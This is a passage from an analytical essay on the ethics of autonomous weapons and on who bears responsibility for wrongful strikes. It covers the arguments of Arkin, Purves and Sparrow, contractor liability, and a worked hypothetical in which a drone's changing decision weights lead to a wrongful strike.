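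Arkin's reasons also support a less drastic design. If the problem is that soldiers shoot out of fear or anger, an automated checker could block those shots while a person still chose every target. A machine that can only prevent killing doesn't raise the dignity objection, since nobody has a right to be killed by a human decision. To justify letting a machine decide to attack, Arkin's supporters would have to show that it does better than a soldier with such a checker.

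### Is ethical judgement a calculation?

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Schwarz similarly criticizes "responsible AI", arguing that engineers and officials mostly ask how a system can meet legal requirements, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical".

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes choose wrongly. The second is that a machine could make the right choice every time and still do something wrong, because it would not act for moral reasons.

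The first claim was more convincing when machines had to follow rules that a programmer wrote. Language models learn from examples instead, and the 92% result shows that they can give mostly correct legal answers. The claim is still convincing in cases like the farmyard, where a model trained on experts' answers can learn only which answer more experts gave.

No test result could refute the second claim. Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. Most people would not want him in the army, even if he never broke a rule. The comparison is not quite fair, because part of the reason to exclude him is that his hatred may later lead him to commit a crime. He also has a bad motive, while a machine has no motive at all. Neither does a landslide, and nobody says that a landslide wrongs the soldier it kills.

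A weapon differs from a landslide because people built it and sent it. Investigators can examine those people's reasons, which can be good or bad. If a commander launches the drone to protect a convoy and has taken care to avoid the village, there are moral reasons for the attack, though not for hitting the particular person it hits. The second claim therefore depends largely on the same question as the dignity argument, which is how closely a human decision must be connected to each death.

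### Who can be responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who that could be when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it does after it has learned from experience.
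- The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target, and the more independently the weapon acts, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
- The machine itself can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who can act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not responsible enough to take the blame.

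The usual reply is that people remain responsible. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The policy is clear, but existing law only partly supports it.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever software they used, and may owe compensation, although victims often can't get it to pay. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who expected the drone to hit a military truck did not intend to attack a family. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but it also fits poorly because a drone cannot commit a crime.

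Manufacturers have considerable protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that documents its classifier's weaknesses may therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one that hides them. That is a sensible incentive, but it moves responsibility to the officials who accepted the weapon. NSPM-11's accountability clause concerns surveillance, free speech and Americans' civil liberties, and doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

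Many wrongful deaths in ordinary war also leave nobody to punish. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war criminal, and the crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed its procedures. If Sparrow's argument requires a guilty individual for every wrongful death, it would therefore rule out ordinary war as well as autonomous weapons.

The argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility is stronger for learning weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. If a commander knows from tests that a drone marks targets near bystanders and launches it over a town anyway, it is fair to blame the commander for knowingly risking other people's lives. Without such tests, the commander could truthfully say that nobody knew. Testing and a rule that makes someone sign for the remaining risk therefore both narrow the gap, but neither makes it fair to blame someone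 for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### A wrongful strike on the convoy's route

Suppose the convoy drone fires at the approaching vehicle, which turns out to be a baker's van. The driver dies, along with two people in the building. The classifier gave a reading of 0.9, but military vehicles were so rare in the district that the real probability was only 0.5. The force therefore attacked despite serious doubt, and the state is responsible whichever remedy the drone used. The individuals who should answer for the strike depend on what investigators find:

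| Remedy | Finding | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary algorithm | The checker counted a missing headcount as an empty building | The engineers who wrote that rule and the reviewers who accepted it |
| Supplementary algorithm | The commander set the threshold at 0.85 despite a warning that military vehicles were rare | The commander |
| Deferral | The operator saw the corrected figure of 0.5 and approved the strike | The operator |
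| Deferral | The operator saw only the uncorrected 0.9 and had twelve seconds to answer | The designers of the request, and the commander if too many drones shared one operator |
| Deferral | Nobody answered, and an advance control directive permitted the strike | The commander who signed it |
| Adaptive weighting | The drone lowered the weight on residents within its approved range | Whoever approved the range |
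| Adaptive weighting | The weight left its approved range | The engineers and testers |

With a supplementary algorithm, people make the decisive choices before the mission and record most of them, so investigators can read the rule, the threshold and the checker's log. But several people each contribute a little, and all of them could be careless without any being reckless enough to punish. The engineer may have expected the military to supply headcounts, the reviewer may have tested only buildings with known numbers of residents, and the commander may have relied on the reviewer.

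Deferral lets investigators name the person who approved a strike, which appeals to a military that wants clear accountability but can be unfair to the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the rest of the system, like the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, raises the question of command responsibility when the window to authorise a strike "is measured in seconds". If an operator approves a strike in twelve seconds based on a misleading figure, knowing who pressed the button doesn't establish who made the mistake. To judge that, investigators would need the request exactly as the operator saw it, the number of other requests waiting, and the operator's record of refusals.

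Responsibility is hardest to trace with adaptive weighting. Suppose the drone took off with a weight of 1.5 on residents' lives and 1 on the crew's. Using the earlier estimates of 1.5 resident deaths if it fired and two crew deaths if it didn't, firing scored −2.25 and holding fire −2.0, so it would have held fire. During the patrol it picked up radio traffic that suggested a large attack, and it lowered the residents' weight to 1.2. Firing then scored −1.8, so it fired.

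The commander had approved any weight from 1 to 2. The decision changes at about 1.33, so the commander had unknowingly approved both firing and holding fire in the same situation. The engineers wrote the rule that links radio traffic to the weight, and the enemy may have faked the traffic. If the drone kept no record of its weights, investigators would see only that it fired on a high reading. They might blame the classifier and never discover that the drone would have held fire with the weights it had at takeoff.
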